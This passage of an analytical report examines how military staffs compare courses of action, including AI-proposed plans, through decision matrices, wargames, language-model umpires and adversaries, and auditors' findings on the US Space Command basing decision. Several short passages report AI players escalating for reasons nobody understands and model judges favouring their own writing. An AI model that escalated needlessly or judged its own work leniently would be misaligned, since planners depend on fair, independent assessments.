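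Deciding early risks locking in a biased choice. Lussier's groups were told to make major changes to the chosen solution only if absolutely necessary, which preserved time for detailed work but also made the choice harder to reverse. If a staff chose an AI-proposed plan after 90 minutes under the same rule, it would need evidence that the plan was unworkable to replace it, and evidence that a rival was better would not be enough. The formula measured the quality of the finished solutions but did not measure how often groups kept the wrong one. A procedure could therefore raise the average quality of plans while making a mistaken choice harder to correct.

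Quick drafting also makes throwaway options easier to produce. An officer who has spent a morning on a rival plan wants it to do well, but nobody has that interest in two extra plans that a tool generated to fill the remaining columns, even if both would work. Kibler and colleagues assumed that every alternative is a serious contender, which becomes harder to ensure unless somebody on the staff has the job of arguing for each one.

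## Whether wargaming each option exposes a weak favourite

A decision matrix combines what a staff already believes about its plans. The COA wargame comes earlier and can reveal problems nobody knew about when drafting them, such as a column arriving too late or two units needing the same bridge. It is therefore the staff's best chance to discover that its favourite is weak. But whoever decides what happens in each turn can protect a plan without changing the matrix's weights.

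### From a turn to a score

A staff wargames each critical event in the operation, such as a river crossing, one at a time. In the Australian version, which Kardos and Chapman (2003) describe in *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, the staff repeats the action, reaction and counteraction until the event has a decisive outcome.

The 120 casualties, 5 hours and 6 regroupings listed for COA 1, the AI-proposed plan in the first matrix, might be only the drafters' estimates. In a hypothetical turn of the wargame, the operations officer sends a tank battalion over the only bridge to block the enemy's road. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, shells the bridge when half the battalion has crossed and sends a column around through a forest. The operations officer detaches two companies from the reserve to stop the column. The umpire rules that the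 bridge stays closed for two hours and that the companies arrive too late.

| Criterion | COA 1 before the turn | COA 1 after the turn | COA 2 | COA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 120 | 135: rank 2 | 100: rank 1 | 150: rank 3 |
| Hours before the enemy reaches the line | 5 | 3: rank 2 | 4: rank 1 | 2: rank 3 |
| Regroupings | 6 | 8: rank 2 | 9: rank 3 | 4: rank 1 |
| Total with equal weights | | 6 | 5 | 7 |

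COA 2 now wins. If the umpire had left the bridge open, COA 1 would have kept its five hours and won 5 to 6, even with the extra casualties and regroupings. The choice depends on one ruling, which the finished matrix does not record.

The staff could also add a second crossing site to COA 1. Improving plans is a proper use of a wargame, but the staff then has to wargame the revised plan and give the other plans the same chance to be revised.

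### What a fair test requires

A fair test pits every option against the same enemy, with equal time and detail. The opposing player must be free to win, and the umpire must not be responsible for any of the plans. These conditions are harder to meet when the AI-proposed course of action is the only one worked out in detail.

Under American doctrine, staffs should play each plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action, as Hanson (2016) notes in *Improving Operational Wargaming*. Three plans therefore require six games, which would take nine to twelve hours by the Army's estimate if each game runs two turns. A staff without that much time may skip the most dangerous enemy course of action for some plans.

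The intelligence officer may play the enemy differently against each option, even if the enemy's forces are the same each time. An AI draft that gives routes and timings for every company lets the officer prepare a specific ambush, but the officer can only play a general defence against a rival plan that consists of an arrow and two sentences.

Unequal wargaming time usually favours the detailed plan. If the staff plays it for three turns and fixes two problems, but plays each rival for one turn and fixes nothing, the detailed plan will look more robust partly because the staff has done more work on it.

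The draft may also include a forecast of the enemy's reactions. An intelligence officer in a hurry could play that forecast, and the enemy would then do what the plan was designed to defeat. The umpire is also tempted to rely on the draft, because it gives crossing times and loss estimates for its own plan, while the umpire has to guess them for the others.

A staff can reduce the imbalance by having software develop the rival plans in as much detail as the AI draft. Alternatively, the staff can take a few minutes to cut the AI draft down to a sketch for the first round.

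### What planning trials have found

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested SWAP, a planning tool that simulates a course of action drawn on a digital map. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 52 final-year cadets in 17 groups. Each group had two hours to plan one battalion operation with SWAP and two hours to plan another by traditional means. Half of the groups used SWAP first.

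The cadets used simulation results when comparing plans. One group found that it would lose the most engineers under one plan, and recommended keeping the engineers behind a squadron until they reached the minefields. A matrix cannot produce new evidence like this, though the group had simulated that plan only as far as one of its objectives.

The simulation ran at about seven times real speed, which was too slow for the cadets to simulate several plans and still finish their briefings. The enemy also followed a prewritten script. Seehuus and colleagues do not report whether the simulation changed which plan the groups recommended. In its normal teaching, the Norwegian Military Academy gives cadets 10 to 12 hours to simulate a plan, but only after they have chosen it, so the simulation can improve that plan but cannot show that a rejected one was better.

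Kardos and Chapman gave two military and three civilian teams 20 minutes to plan before each battle in the computer wargame Janus. The teams settled on one course of action early and spent the rest of the time refining it. The researchers found no strong link between how the teams planned and their ratio of kills to losses. Five teams are too few to rule out such a link, and 20 minutes was too short for any team to wargame several options properly.

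Staffs with more time sometimes wargame before choosing. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* describes how planners at the American headquarters in Iraq ran two wargames to develop and compare their courses of action, playing through 2011 one quarter at a time. They planned a third to refine whichever option the commander picked.

None of these accounts shows how often a wargame makes a favourite lose. The figures that officers produce without a simulation may also be unreliable, because the officers in the river experiment had little confidence in their own forecasts.

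### Japan's naval wargames, 1941 and 1942

The Japanese navy's records and memoirs describe wargames that changed plans and one that became notorious for protecting a plan. In September 1941, according to Hanson, officers played the attack on Pearl Harbor against a team led by Captain Kanji Ogawa, an intelligence officer who had been naval attaché in Washington. Ogawa's patrols found the attackers, disrupted both waves and sank two carriers. The staff changed the route so that the force would approach from the north and make a fast run south overnight. Another game showed that a shortage of tankers would cut the force to three carriers, so the planners found more tankers and eventually sent six carriers.

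In February 1942 the Japanese navy wargamed an attack on the British in India, an option that Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki favoured. The results were poor and the idea soon faded. The players had worried about finding the enemy fleet and about their own ships' vulnerability to aircraft.

Both worries applied equally to the Midway plan of Ugaki's superior, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, but they did not stop it. An American air raid on Japan had rallied support for the plan. Ugaki was chief umpire when the staff wargamed it in early May aboard the battleship *Yamato*.

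Hanson describes two results that the umpires overruled. In one, the player commanding the American side brought carriers in early on the Japanese flank and did heavy damage. An umpire declared the move "impossible", repositioned the American carriers and replayed the turn. In the other, bombers based on Midway scored nine hits and sank the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. Japan lost four carriers in the battle a month later.

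The bomber story is more famous than it should be. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that high-altitude bombers from Midway attacked the carriers in the real battle and hit nothing, so Ugaki's correction was reasonable. The museum also traces the story to a single eyewitness, the airman Mitsuo Fuchida, who made false claims about other events, including that he attended the Japanese surrender. Hanson identifies Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, as the umpire whose ruling Ugaki changed, so their book may draw on two witnesses, though not independent ones.

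The ruling on the flank attack is the better example of protecting a favourite. Hanson's sources for it include another Japanese writer, Masataka Chihaya, and the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command also accepts the account, and its *H-006-1* describes the opposing player as having done "exactly what Nimitz did", referring to the American admiral. The umpire may have sincerely thought the move impossible, because the plan assumed that the American fleet would still be in Hawaii. But the game should have tested that assumption, and the umpire instead used it to prevent the test.

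Hanson accepts that umpires may overrule a result when they need to correct a gross error or serve another purpose of the game, provided they record what they changed and why. Peter Perla, a historian of wargaming whom Stumptner (1991) quotes in an online discussion, argued that the real failure at Midway was ignoring the questions that play had raised. The wargame had exposed the carriers' vulnerability to an ambush, but the plan hardly changed. Yamamoto had asked what the carriers would do if American ships ambushed them, and told their commander to keep half of one group of bombers armed with torpedoes, but the commander did not follow this order in the battle.

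### Language models as umpires

Wargamers distinguish rigid adjudication, in which rules and tables decide the result, from free adjudication, in which an umpire uses judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules and may adjust the result. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much the choice of method matters when the umpire is a language model.

The test used 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident. For each action, a scripted player stated the odds of success and listed points for and against. The umpire turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the actions and the dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire, so any change in outcome came from the umpire's ruling. The umpires were Anthropic's Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rulebook alone, and a panel of four models from different developers.

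Epstein also ran the same models again on the same actions. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed from one run to the next:

| Model | Starts from the rulebook's target | Sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more than these reruns did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A staff that wants stable rulings should therefore decide how much freedom the umpire has before it chooses a model.

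These rates matter a great deal when each plan depends on one critical ruling, as COA 1 did at the bridge. With three such plans, the chance that a rerun changes at least one critical ruling is about 38 percent under free adjudication and about 13 percent under semi-rigid adjudication. The calculation is rough because it treats the rulings as independent and assumes that the rates from Epstein's exercise apply to battle plans.

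Totals can hide changes to individual outcomes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8. An auditor who checked whether a model was generally too lenient would have missed most of these reversals. Epstein suggests counting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. In the exercise, a finding that depended on 15 rulings changed in frequency on every rerun, while a finding that depended on 190 changed on only one.

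The models also gave little warning of doubtful rulings. In 1,511 rulings, no panel member used the option to report uncertainty. The panel was just as likely to differ from the rulebook when its members agreed closely as when they were far apart.

Rules can also be biased. In Epstein's rulebook, an action with stated odds of 60 percent succeeds on a roll of 9 or more. If its player lists three more advantages than drawbacks, it succeeds on a 6 or more, which raises its chance to 75 percent. Such a rule would give a fluent AI draft with a long list of advantages an edge over a hand-drawn rival with no list.

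Epstein measured how consistent the rulings were, but consistent rulings can still be wrong. The study did not measure accuracy because the exercise had no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions.

### Language models as the enemy

Models now play the opposing side as well. In June 2025, *WGSR-Bench*, a test of strategic reasoning in wargames, described language models' abilities as at an early stage. By November 2026, a practitioner writing in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* considered it normal for a model to play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy and help with rulings. Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (2026) reports that US Marines and other service members were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Such a contest tests how well AI plays,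 but an AI that plays well may not play as a real enemy would.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how strange people are. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game with AI players on both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows why AI players escalate. If a model tends to escalate whatever the real enemy would do, it may defeat a plan that would have worked against that enemy. This could skew the comparison between plans, because a cautious plan and a bold one may trigger different amounts of escalation.

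An adaptive enemy is still better for comparing plans than a scripted one. In *IFPV* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues built a system in which language-model agents draft a plan and a separately trained opponent fights it in a simulator. The opponent predicts where the most important units will go and moves its defences and fire to meet them. Its average suppression rate, a measure of how hard it pressed the planned force, was 31.8 percent higher than that of a traditional rule-based opponent.

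A plan that survives the scripted opponent may therefore be weaker than it looks. But if the stronger opponent hurts every plan by the same amount, the favourite still wins, so a staff needs to know whether the order of the plans changes. Huang and colleagues also found that their agents' plans succeeded 19.4 percent more often than plans a language model wrote in a single step. That supports the drafting method, though some tactics that work in the simulator may fail in a real battle.

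### One model in every role

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a single system to cover planning from intelligence analysis through drafting and wargaming to the choice of a plan. They note that public evaluations of such complete systems are scarce. Joining the steps would save time, but a single language model that drafts the plan, plays the enemy and judges the result may repeat the same mistake in all three roles.

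Suppose a model misses a serious flaw in one plan out of five. If an independent enemy player also misses it one time in five, only one plan in 25 gets through with its flaw undetected. If the same model plays the enemy and has the same blind spot, as many as one in five could get through. A model that always overlooks attacks through the forest will neither defend against one when drafting the plan nor attempt one when playing the enemy.

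A model acting as judge may also favour its own writing. Epstein cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models prefer their own text, and that this preference is stronger when they are better at recognising it. Epstein also cites a study that found models favour longer answers. Epstein's own experiment tested neither problem in a wargame, because its players followed fixed scripts.

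Wargaming can still be useful when the same model drafts and tests the plans. A model told to attack a plan may find flaws it missed while drafting, just as people do when they consider the opposite. Some shared errors also cancel out. If a model underestimates every crossing time by an hour and all three plans cross the same river once, the ranking may not change. The error matters when only the AI-proposed COA depends on a fast crossing, and a model that underestimates crossing times is likely to propose such a plan.

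Having a different developer's model play the enemy removes some of the overlap, although models trained on similar material may still share mistakes. An officer who knows the real enemy and did not help draft any of the plans is a more independent opponent.

### Playing every plan a thousand times

The best reply to these worries is that simulations are becoming quick to run. *Turn Zero* describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls before people play it. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes AI agents partly on the number of plans they let a staff test. If each run takes seconds, a staff no longer has any reason to play only the favourite, and the Norwegian cadets' main difficulty disappears.

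Repeating the wargame also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose COA 2 would succeed 60 percent of the time and the AI-proposed COA 55 percent. If the staff plays each plan once, there is a 27 percent chance that only COA 2 succeeds and a 22 percent chance that only the AI-proposed COA does. The rest of the time, both succeed or both fail. Playing each plan once is barely better than a coin toss at finding the better plan. With 1,000 runs of each, COA 2 succeeds more often than the AI-proposed COA about 99 percent of the time.

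But repetition does not correct an error in the simulation. If the software overstates the AI-proposed COA's chance of success as 65 percent instead of 55, a set of 1,000 runs will rank the wrong plan first about 99 percent of the time. The large number of runs would make this result look more trustworthy than a single game between officers. A staff therefore has to vary the enemy's behaviour and the assumptions behind the rulings as well as the random outcomes.

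Quick wargame runs are most useful for finding the conditions under which the favourite loses. In *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), Turn Zero recommends letting AI draft rulings but leaving the decision to a person. The runs might show that COA 1 fails whenever the enemy closes the bridge. An officer who drafted none of the plans could then judge how likely that is and write down the reason for that judgement before anyone scores tempo.

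## What staffs do with the matrix in practice

Accounts of staff work suggest that many staffs favour one plan before they compare it with others, and that they skip or shorten parts of the procedure. None of these accounts measures how often a staff changes its weights to make that plan win. The accounts also differ in reliability. Auditors can demand documents and question the people involved. Observers at the Army's training centres watch many units, but they publish recurring faults without rates. Surveys record officers' opinions of the procedure, and individual officers and instructors report what they remember.

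### The directed plan and its companions

The complaint about throwaway options is testimony from Brender, a former instructor, who writes that planners are used to producing the plan they were directed to produce and adding two weak ones, so choosing between the three feels redundant. Brender doesn't say how many staffs do this. The habit isn't new, since Fallesen's 1993 review mentioned it.

A staff that compares its favourite plan with two throwaway options rarely needs to adjust the weights, because the favourite already leads on most criteria. An inspector who checked only for altered weights would miss the problem.

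Schmitt, a Marine reserve major, recalls in *How We Decide* comparing two options side by side only once in 12 years as an active-duty infantryman, and on that occasion following instinct instead of the analysis. Schmitt uses the anecdote to argue that the Marines should teach more intuitive decision-making, so it is not neutral evidence. Schmitt also advises officers who mainly want to protect themselves to stick to analysis, because "you'll always have an excuse".

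Schmitt did not rework the analysis to make it agree with the instinct. When a commander openly overrules a matrix, later readers can examine the disagreement, but if the staff changes the weights instead, the record doesn't show it.

Brender tells officers who would rather write only one plan that the two they reject can still be useful. A rejected plan that could have worked can become a fallback if the situation changes, or the basis of a deception, since the enemy will find it believable. A throwaway option serves neither purpose, so a staff that expects to reuse its rejected plans has a practical reason to make them sound.

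### Measured risks as criteria

In Brender's remedy, the risk-decision methodology, the staff draws its criteria from the dangers it identifies during mission analysis. It lists the obstacles to success, such as an enemy battalion, a long approach march or a shortage of fuel, and rates each risk by likelihood and severity. As far as possible, it keeps to things it can count. Brender leaves out public sentiment and the enemy's resolve because nobody can measure them and combat affects them only indirectly.

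Planners then think of general ways to counter each risk. Against air defences, they might use artillery to suppress the enemy's weapons or a deception to draw attention elsewhere. Different counters lead to different plans, which should give the staff real alternatives. After the wargame, the staff takes two to four of the highest risks as its criteria. At least one must be a risk to the mission, such as arriving late, and at least one a risk to the force, such as losing troops. The plan that reduces total weighted risk the most ranks first.

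Identifying risks before drafting plans makes it harder to invent criteria that suit a finished plan. But the staff can keep revising its view of the risks during the wargame and chooses the final few risks afterwards, so a planner who favours one plan could still influence which are chosen.

Brender's method requires risk to the mission to outweigh risk to the force, but leaves the amount "completely at the planner's discretion". In Brender's example, suppression stops enemy air-defence fire for 60 minutes and deception stops it for 30. Suppose that suppression therefore scores 100 for reducing risk to the mission and deception scores 50, but that suppression scores only 20 for reducing risk to the force, because it exposes the guns to return fire, while deception scores 80. Brender's rule allows a planner to give mission risk 52 percent of the weight, in which case deception wins by 64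 to 62, or to give it twice the weight of force risk, in which case suppression wins by 73 to 60.

### What observers saw at the training centres

Army units practise against a live opposing force at the National Training Center in California and the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Observers accompany them, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned publishes accounts of recurring faults.

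Marr (2001), in *The Military Decision Making Process*, combined these observations with Army Research Institute studies. The sources broadly agreed that tactical units did not understand or follow the planning procedure. Some units changed it or skipped critical steps, and others completed the steps but couldn't explain why. Staffs were also inexperienced, so the commander and the operations officer did the work themselves. In such a headquarters, the people who score the courses of action are also the ones most likely to favour one of them.

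Smith (1998), in *Incorporating Feedback into the Military Decision Making Process to Improve Decision Making*, quotes more specific faults. At the National Training Center, operations officers usually concentrated on manoeuvre during the wargame, and units expected their artillery and air liaison officers only to watch. At the Joint Readiness Training Center, units left logistics officers out of drafting and wargaming, and often did not estimate casualties. Smith concluded that almost all the faults were missing steps rather than bad judgments.

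These omissions affect the matrix because the staff must still score each plan on casualties and supply. If the logistics officer was not at the wargame and nobody estimated losses, those scores depend on what the planners in the room assume. An officer who favours a plan can then improve its score without changing the weights.

The observations are more than 25 years old and concern battalions and brigades in training. Only recurring faults were published, and Smith selected those that suggested a cause and an effect. They show that units ran incomplete wargames, but they don't show how often this happened or how often a staff skipped the comparison of plans altogether.

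The survey evidence is thinner. Marr quotes a 1992 survey of battalion commanders as finding the procedure "of limited applicability". Marr also cites research in which instructors on a course for commanders reported that their students found the procedure acceptable but too slow. Both record opinions about the procedure's usefulness, not what staffs did.

Marr defends the procedure, arguing that group discussion, detailed analysis and wargaming counteract bias when staffs use them properly. On this view, the Army needs better training and clearer manuals. That may be right, but tactical staffs will usually be short of time and need a safeguard that works under those conditions.

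### Advice to game the method

On *Puppet Mastery*, a website for staff officers, Downes-Martin goes much further than the training-centre observers, calling most of the mathematical methods popular with senior leaders "junk arithmetic". Downes-Martin also objects that putting a number on a professional judgment leaves it as subjective as before and hides that subjectivity.

Downes-Martin says staff officers should first explain to their superior what is wrong with an unsound method and advise against using it. They could instead write out each plan's advantages and disadvantages, or explicitly account for the method's known faults, which takes longer. If the superior still insists on the method, Downes-Martin considers it the officer's "ethical duty to game the method" so that the plan the officer's own analysis supports ranks as high as possible. Downes-Martin adds that leaders who ignore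 expert advice about numbers should expect staff to manipulate their decisions unnoticed.

This argument is about what officers ought to do, so it doesn't show how many do it. But it suggests that officers who tune a matrix are not necessarily lazy or dishonest by their own standards. They may sincerely believe that the method is broken and that the country will be safer if the right plan wins.

The argument is hard to reconcile with Downes-Martin's own view that there is rarely an objectively best option and that competent people can rationally prefer different ones. If so, the choice belongs to the commander, and an officer who secretly steers the result replaces the commander's preference with their own. The problem is worse if several officers do this for different plans, because the total then mostly reflects who was best at steering it. An officer who distrusts the arithmetic can say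 so in the decision briefing and openly recommend a different plan.

The written alternative, a list of advantages and disadvantages, has no weights to tune, but the writer can still put five small advantages beside one grave disadvantage and leave the commander to weigh them.

### The headquarters of US Space Command

Auditors have examined in detail the disputed scoring process used to choose a permanent headquarters for US Space Command, which directs American military operations in space. That decision took most of a year and used public criteria, whereas a staff may compare battle plans overnight. But investigators obtained drafts and emails that few field headquarters would keep.

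The command's temporary headquarters was at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. In 2020 the Air Force invited communities across the country to compete for the permanent headquarters, and 50 qualified for scoring. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force Selection Process for the Permanent Location* (2022), the Secretary of Defense approved four factors, divided into 21 criteria, before any community applied. The assistant secretary responsible for bases divided 100 points among them. Five teams, kept apart from one another, each scored a different group of criteria, and Huntsville, Alabama, came first. Up to this point, the process resembled what psychologists recommend for structured judgments.

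Six sites went on to a second round, in which the Air Force dropped the points. It sorted the sites into a top, middle and bottom third on each criterion and displayed the result as a colour chart. The chart could easily give a reader a different impression of what mattered:

| Factor | Points in the first round | Number of criteria | Share if all 21 criteria count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 40 | 4 | 19% |
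| Capacity | 30 | 8 | 38% |
| Community | 15 | 5 | 24% |
| Costs | 15 | 4 | 19% |

Simply counting each site's good marks would have cut the weight of Mission by more than half. Officials said they applied no weights in this round, but GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2022) found that the Air Force's documents described some criteria as counting more than others, without always showing how. Huntsville again ranked first overall, but the DoD Office of Inspector General could not determine how the chart produced that ranking.

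The Air Force had also redefined some criteria between the rounds. "Available qualified workforce" first meant people in technical occupations, such as computer systems analysts and aerospace engineers. It later meant people with experience of warfighting, including in space. On this criterion, one site rose from last of the six to the top third. Air Force officials called the changes refinements, but GAO found that the underlying requirements had changed. Space Command's commander wanted a change because the first definition overlooked skills that any such headquarters needs. In a note on one slide, the Air Force acknowledged the view that certain criteria were there to "artificially drive decision makers" towards the interim headquarters.

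Staff finished the colour chart on January 7, 2021. On Base reported that Colorado Springs ranked fourth in the first round and fifth in the second, citing Alabama news outlets' account of an unpublished version of the GAO report. Senior generals who saw the chart raised concerns. At about the same time, the Space Force said it could halve its staff of about 1,000 at Peterson, and Space Command said it might manage with about 1,000 people instead of 1,450. With these reductions, the command could renovate an existing building at Peterson and be fully ready sooner. Air Force officials told GAO that they received no documents supporting the reductions.

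On January 8, the assistant secretary added a fifth factor, how long Space Command would need to become fully operational. The January 10 draft of the decision matrix listed Colorado Springs as the preferred site. Officials met with the President on January 11, and the January 12 matrix listed Huntsville as the preferred site.

The published copies do not show the ratings, so readers cannot tell how much the fifth factor contributed to either result. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Report Continues USPACECOM HQ Saga*, the inspector general accepted the new factor as "reasonable" but called two late ratings in favour of Colorado Springs "not supportable".

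The inspector general concluded that the process complied with law and policy and was a reasonable way to identify Huntsville. Investigators confirmed the second-round rankings on 10 of the 21 criteria. They found the rankings on another eight reasonable but could not fully verify them. They could not judge the remaining three: childcare, housing affordability, and access to military and veteran support. Those three had counted for only 8 of the 100 points in the first round. The basing office had not created the working papers that an outsider would need to check the rankings, because "it was not required to make the decision".

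GAO measured the process against 21 of its own best practices and found that the process fully or substantially met seven. It judged that the criteria reflected the mission and did not depend on a particular site. The Air Force set the first-round weights early, as GAO recommends, but did not record its reasons for them. It tested different methods of scoring and ranking but did not use a sensitivity analysis to tell decision makers how uncertain the result was. *Air Force Cut Corners, Couldn't Say Who Decided on Space Command Move* (Military.com, 2022) reports that GAO did not assess whether choosing Huntsville was acceptable.

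Neither auditor concluded that anyone had tuned the weights to make a site win. The disputed changes were to criteria and ratings, and new information arrived as the recommendation was changing. This makes it hard to infer anyone's motives from the case, but it is good evidence that the top-ranked site in a decision table can change twice in a week while the sites stay the same.

GAO later reported that the Air Force had re-evaluated the sites and again preferred Huntsville in June 2023. President Biden chose Colorado Springs in July 2023, and President Trump reversed that decision in September 2025.

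### The case that staffs tune their weights

The charge of weight tuning combines four premises:

1. The staff or its commander prefers a plan before the comparison.
2. The staff has discretion over the weights.
3. The staff can see how each change of weight affects the total.
4. The commander, or whoever else reviews the choice, sees only the final table.

If all four are true, a winning total does not show that the favoured plan could have lost. The table would look the same whether or not anyone had cheated.

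There is good evidence that preferences form early. Doctrine allows commanders to name options in their guidance, Brender describes directed plans, and nearly every team in the river experiment reached a conclusion early. An early preference can still be correct, and some officers in the experiment later changed their minds.

Staffs also have wide discretion in choosing criteria, before they set any weights. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, counts about 19 suggested criteria in the Marine Corps planning manual and doubts the value of so long a list. There are 3,876 ways to choose four criteria from 19. This discretion has limits, because some plans cannot win under any set of weights, as the arithmetic showed, and in the Army the commander must approve the criteria and weights. But approval does little if nobody records the reasons for each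 weight, and GAO found no such record even for a decision that took months.

Anyone who fills in the matrix on a spreadsheet can watch the totals change. Programs like SquidMat also show the weights at which a different plan would win, which is as useful for manipulating a result as for checking it. Seeing the totals while setting the weights is the easiest of the four conditions to remove. One officer can withhold the scores while others set the weights, so that nobody setting a weight knows which plan it helps.

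How much of the matrix a reviewer sees varies. Before the White House meeting on Space Command, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended leaving out the colour chart and giving the President the conclusions in narrative form. This is ordinary practice for a busy reader, and the inspector general did not describe it as concealment. But the chart ranked Huntsville first, and the January 10 draft of the document that replaced it named Colorado Springs as the preferred location. In a field headquarters, earlier versions of a matrix may not survive.

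The evidence therefore supports the claim that a finished matrix is weak evidence of a genuine comparison, but not the stronger claim that staffs usually tune their weights. Downes-Martin recommends tuning, and the river experiment found judged scores that suspiciously matched the teams' choices, but neither source documents an officer changing a weight after seeing a total. Throwaway options may also make tuning unnecessary in many headquarters.

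None of the four premises depends on who drafted the favoured plan. A staff has the same discretion whether it likes an AI-proposed COA, likes its commander's idea, or wants the AI-proposed COA to lose.

### Revising weights as a way of learning

Many decision analysts would reject the assumption that the weights people state first are the honest ones. People seldom know in advance how many casualties an hour is worth. They give a rough answer, see what it implies, disagree with it, and correct either the weight or their opinion of the plan. Lawrence Phillips, a British decision analyst, argued in the 1980s that a group should keep revising its model until revision produces no new intuitions about the problem. On this view, forbidding changes after the first total would hold the group to its least considered judgment.

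The earlier swing-weighting example shows how reasonable such a change can be. In that example, an hour was worth 20 points, the same as ten casualties, and COA 1, the AI-proposed plan, led COA 2 by 144 points to 140.

Suppose the commander sees this result, thinks about what valuing an hour at ten casualties would mean, and raises the value of saving 50 casualties from 100 points to 120. An hour is now worth about eight casualties, and COA 2 wins 160 to 156. The new table would be the same whether the commander had properly understood the trade-off for the first time or had simply wanted COA 2.

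The Air Force gave a practical version of this reply when it defended redefining its workforce criterion. Officials said they had learned more precisely what the headquarters needed. The experiments on listing objectives also found that people forget important objectives at the start. A rule that treated every late change to the criteria as cheating would punish staffs for noticing their mistakes.

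But a sincere feeling of discovery doesn't show that a revision is sound. In the job-offer experiments, people had no intention to deceive, but their weights still moved towards the option they were choosing. A commander whose values have drifted in this way will also report having thought harder about the problem. The analysts' reply therefore justifies allowing revisions but gives an outsider no reason to trust a particular one.

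### Signs that a revision is honest

A staff can make the difference easier to see by having anyone who proposes a change write down the old weight, the new weight and the reason before anyone recalculates the total. The writer then cannot fit the reason to the new total. This works only if the writer can't calculate the total privately, so somebody else has to hold the scores, and that person should not be the officer who proposed the favoured plan.

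A reason for changing the weights should also state a trade-off that applies to every plan, such as "Nine more casualties are too many for one hour." A reason like "The weights undervalue COA 2" refers only to the desired result. A colleague can test a stated trade-off by offering the commander the same trade in a different setting, without naming any plan. In the example, the commander should accept nine more casualties for an hour under the old weights and refuse under the new ones. A commander who refuses the trade when it would help COA 1 but accepts it when it would help COA 2 is favoring COA 2 and has not changed how they value casualties against time.

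When there are several changes, their direction is informative, because honest corrections should sometimes hurt the favourite. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt it, five in a row would all help only about 3 percent of the time. Five helpful changes in a row are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove tuning, because a commander's favourite and the corrected weights may reflect the same real concern for speed or safety.

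The point at which a staff stops revising the weights also matters. A staff that is justifying a choice can stop as soon as its favourite moves ahead, whereas one that is learning about its values has reason to check every weight, including those that already suit it. A log of each version would show which of these happened, and giving the commander the first table as well as the last would add one page.

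New evidence needs a source that others can check, and the staff has to apply it to every plan. The fifth factor in the Space Command case was plausible, since a headquarters that is ready sooner is worth more, and it might have belonged in the comparison from the start. But its advocates raised it after seeing a ranking they disliked, and the late ratings lacked evidence because the Air Force had no documents to support the staffing cuts behind the faster schedule.

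Smith proposed a short after-action review at the end of each planning cycle to examine how the staff reached its decision while the details are fresh. That would be a good time to read the log. Weeks later, the staff could compare the scores with the results of the plan it carried out and see whether it keeps overrating its favourites on the same criteria.

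## Experiments on people advised by AI

Most experiments on AI advice give people a question with a known answer, show them what the software recommends, and count how often they follow it. Few participants are military officers, and the tasks include judging house prices and swapping ingredients in a meal. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether comparing options more carefully helps people reject bad AI advice without rejecting good advice.

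### Counting the two errors

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. A staff that adopted every AI-proposed COA would never under-rely, and a staff that refused them all would never over-rely, so neither rate means much alone. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and O and U are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, the share of all cases that end in one of these errors is

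(1 − p) × O + p × U

Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and a staff accepts 60 percent of its bad plans (over-reliance) and rejects 10 percent of its good ones (under-reliance). The staff makes one of these errors in 25 percent of cases. If a new procedure cuts over-reliance to 40 percent but raises under-reliance to 20 percent, the total rises to 26 percent, even though the staff accepts a third fewer bad plans.

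Researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance in different ways. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the analysis covers only the cases where the two differ. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that participants switch to, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones they do not switch to. Other experiments count everyone whose final answer matches the AI's, so they need an unaided group to show how often people make the same mistake without seeing its advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) calculated how often unaided participants would have seemed to over-rely. Such matches would be common in a choice between three plans.

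For numerical answers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice. If an officer scores a plan's protection at 40, sees that the software gave it 60 and changes the score to 50, the weight of advice is 0.5. Researchers could use this to measure an AI's influence on a single cell of a decision matrix.

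Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Another limit is that most earlier studies, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers, whereas a choice between battle plans seldom has a known right answer.

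### Making people think before they accept

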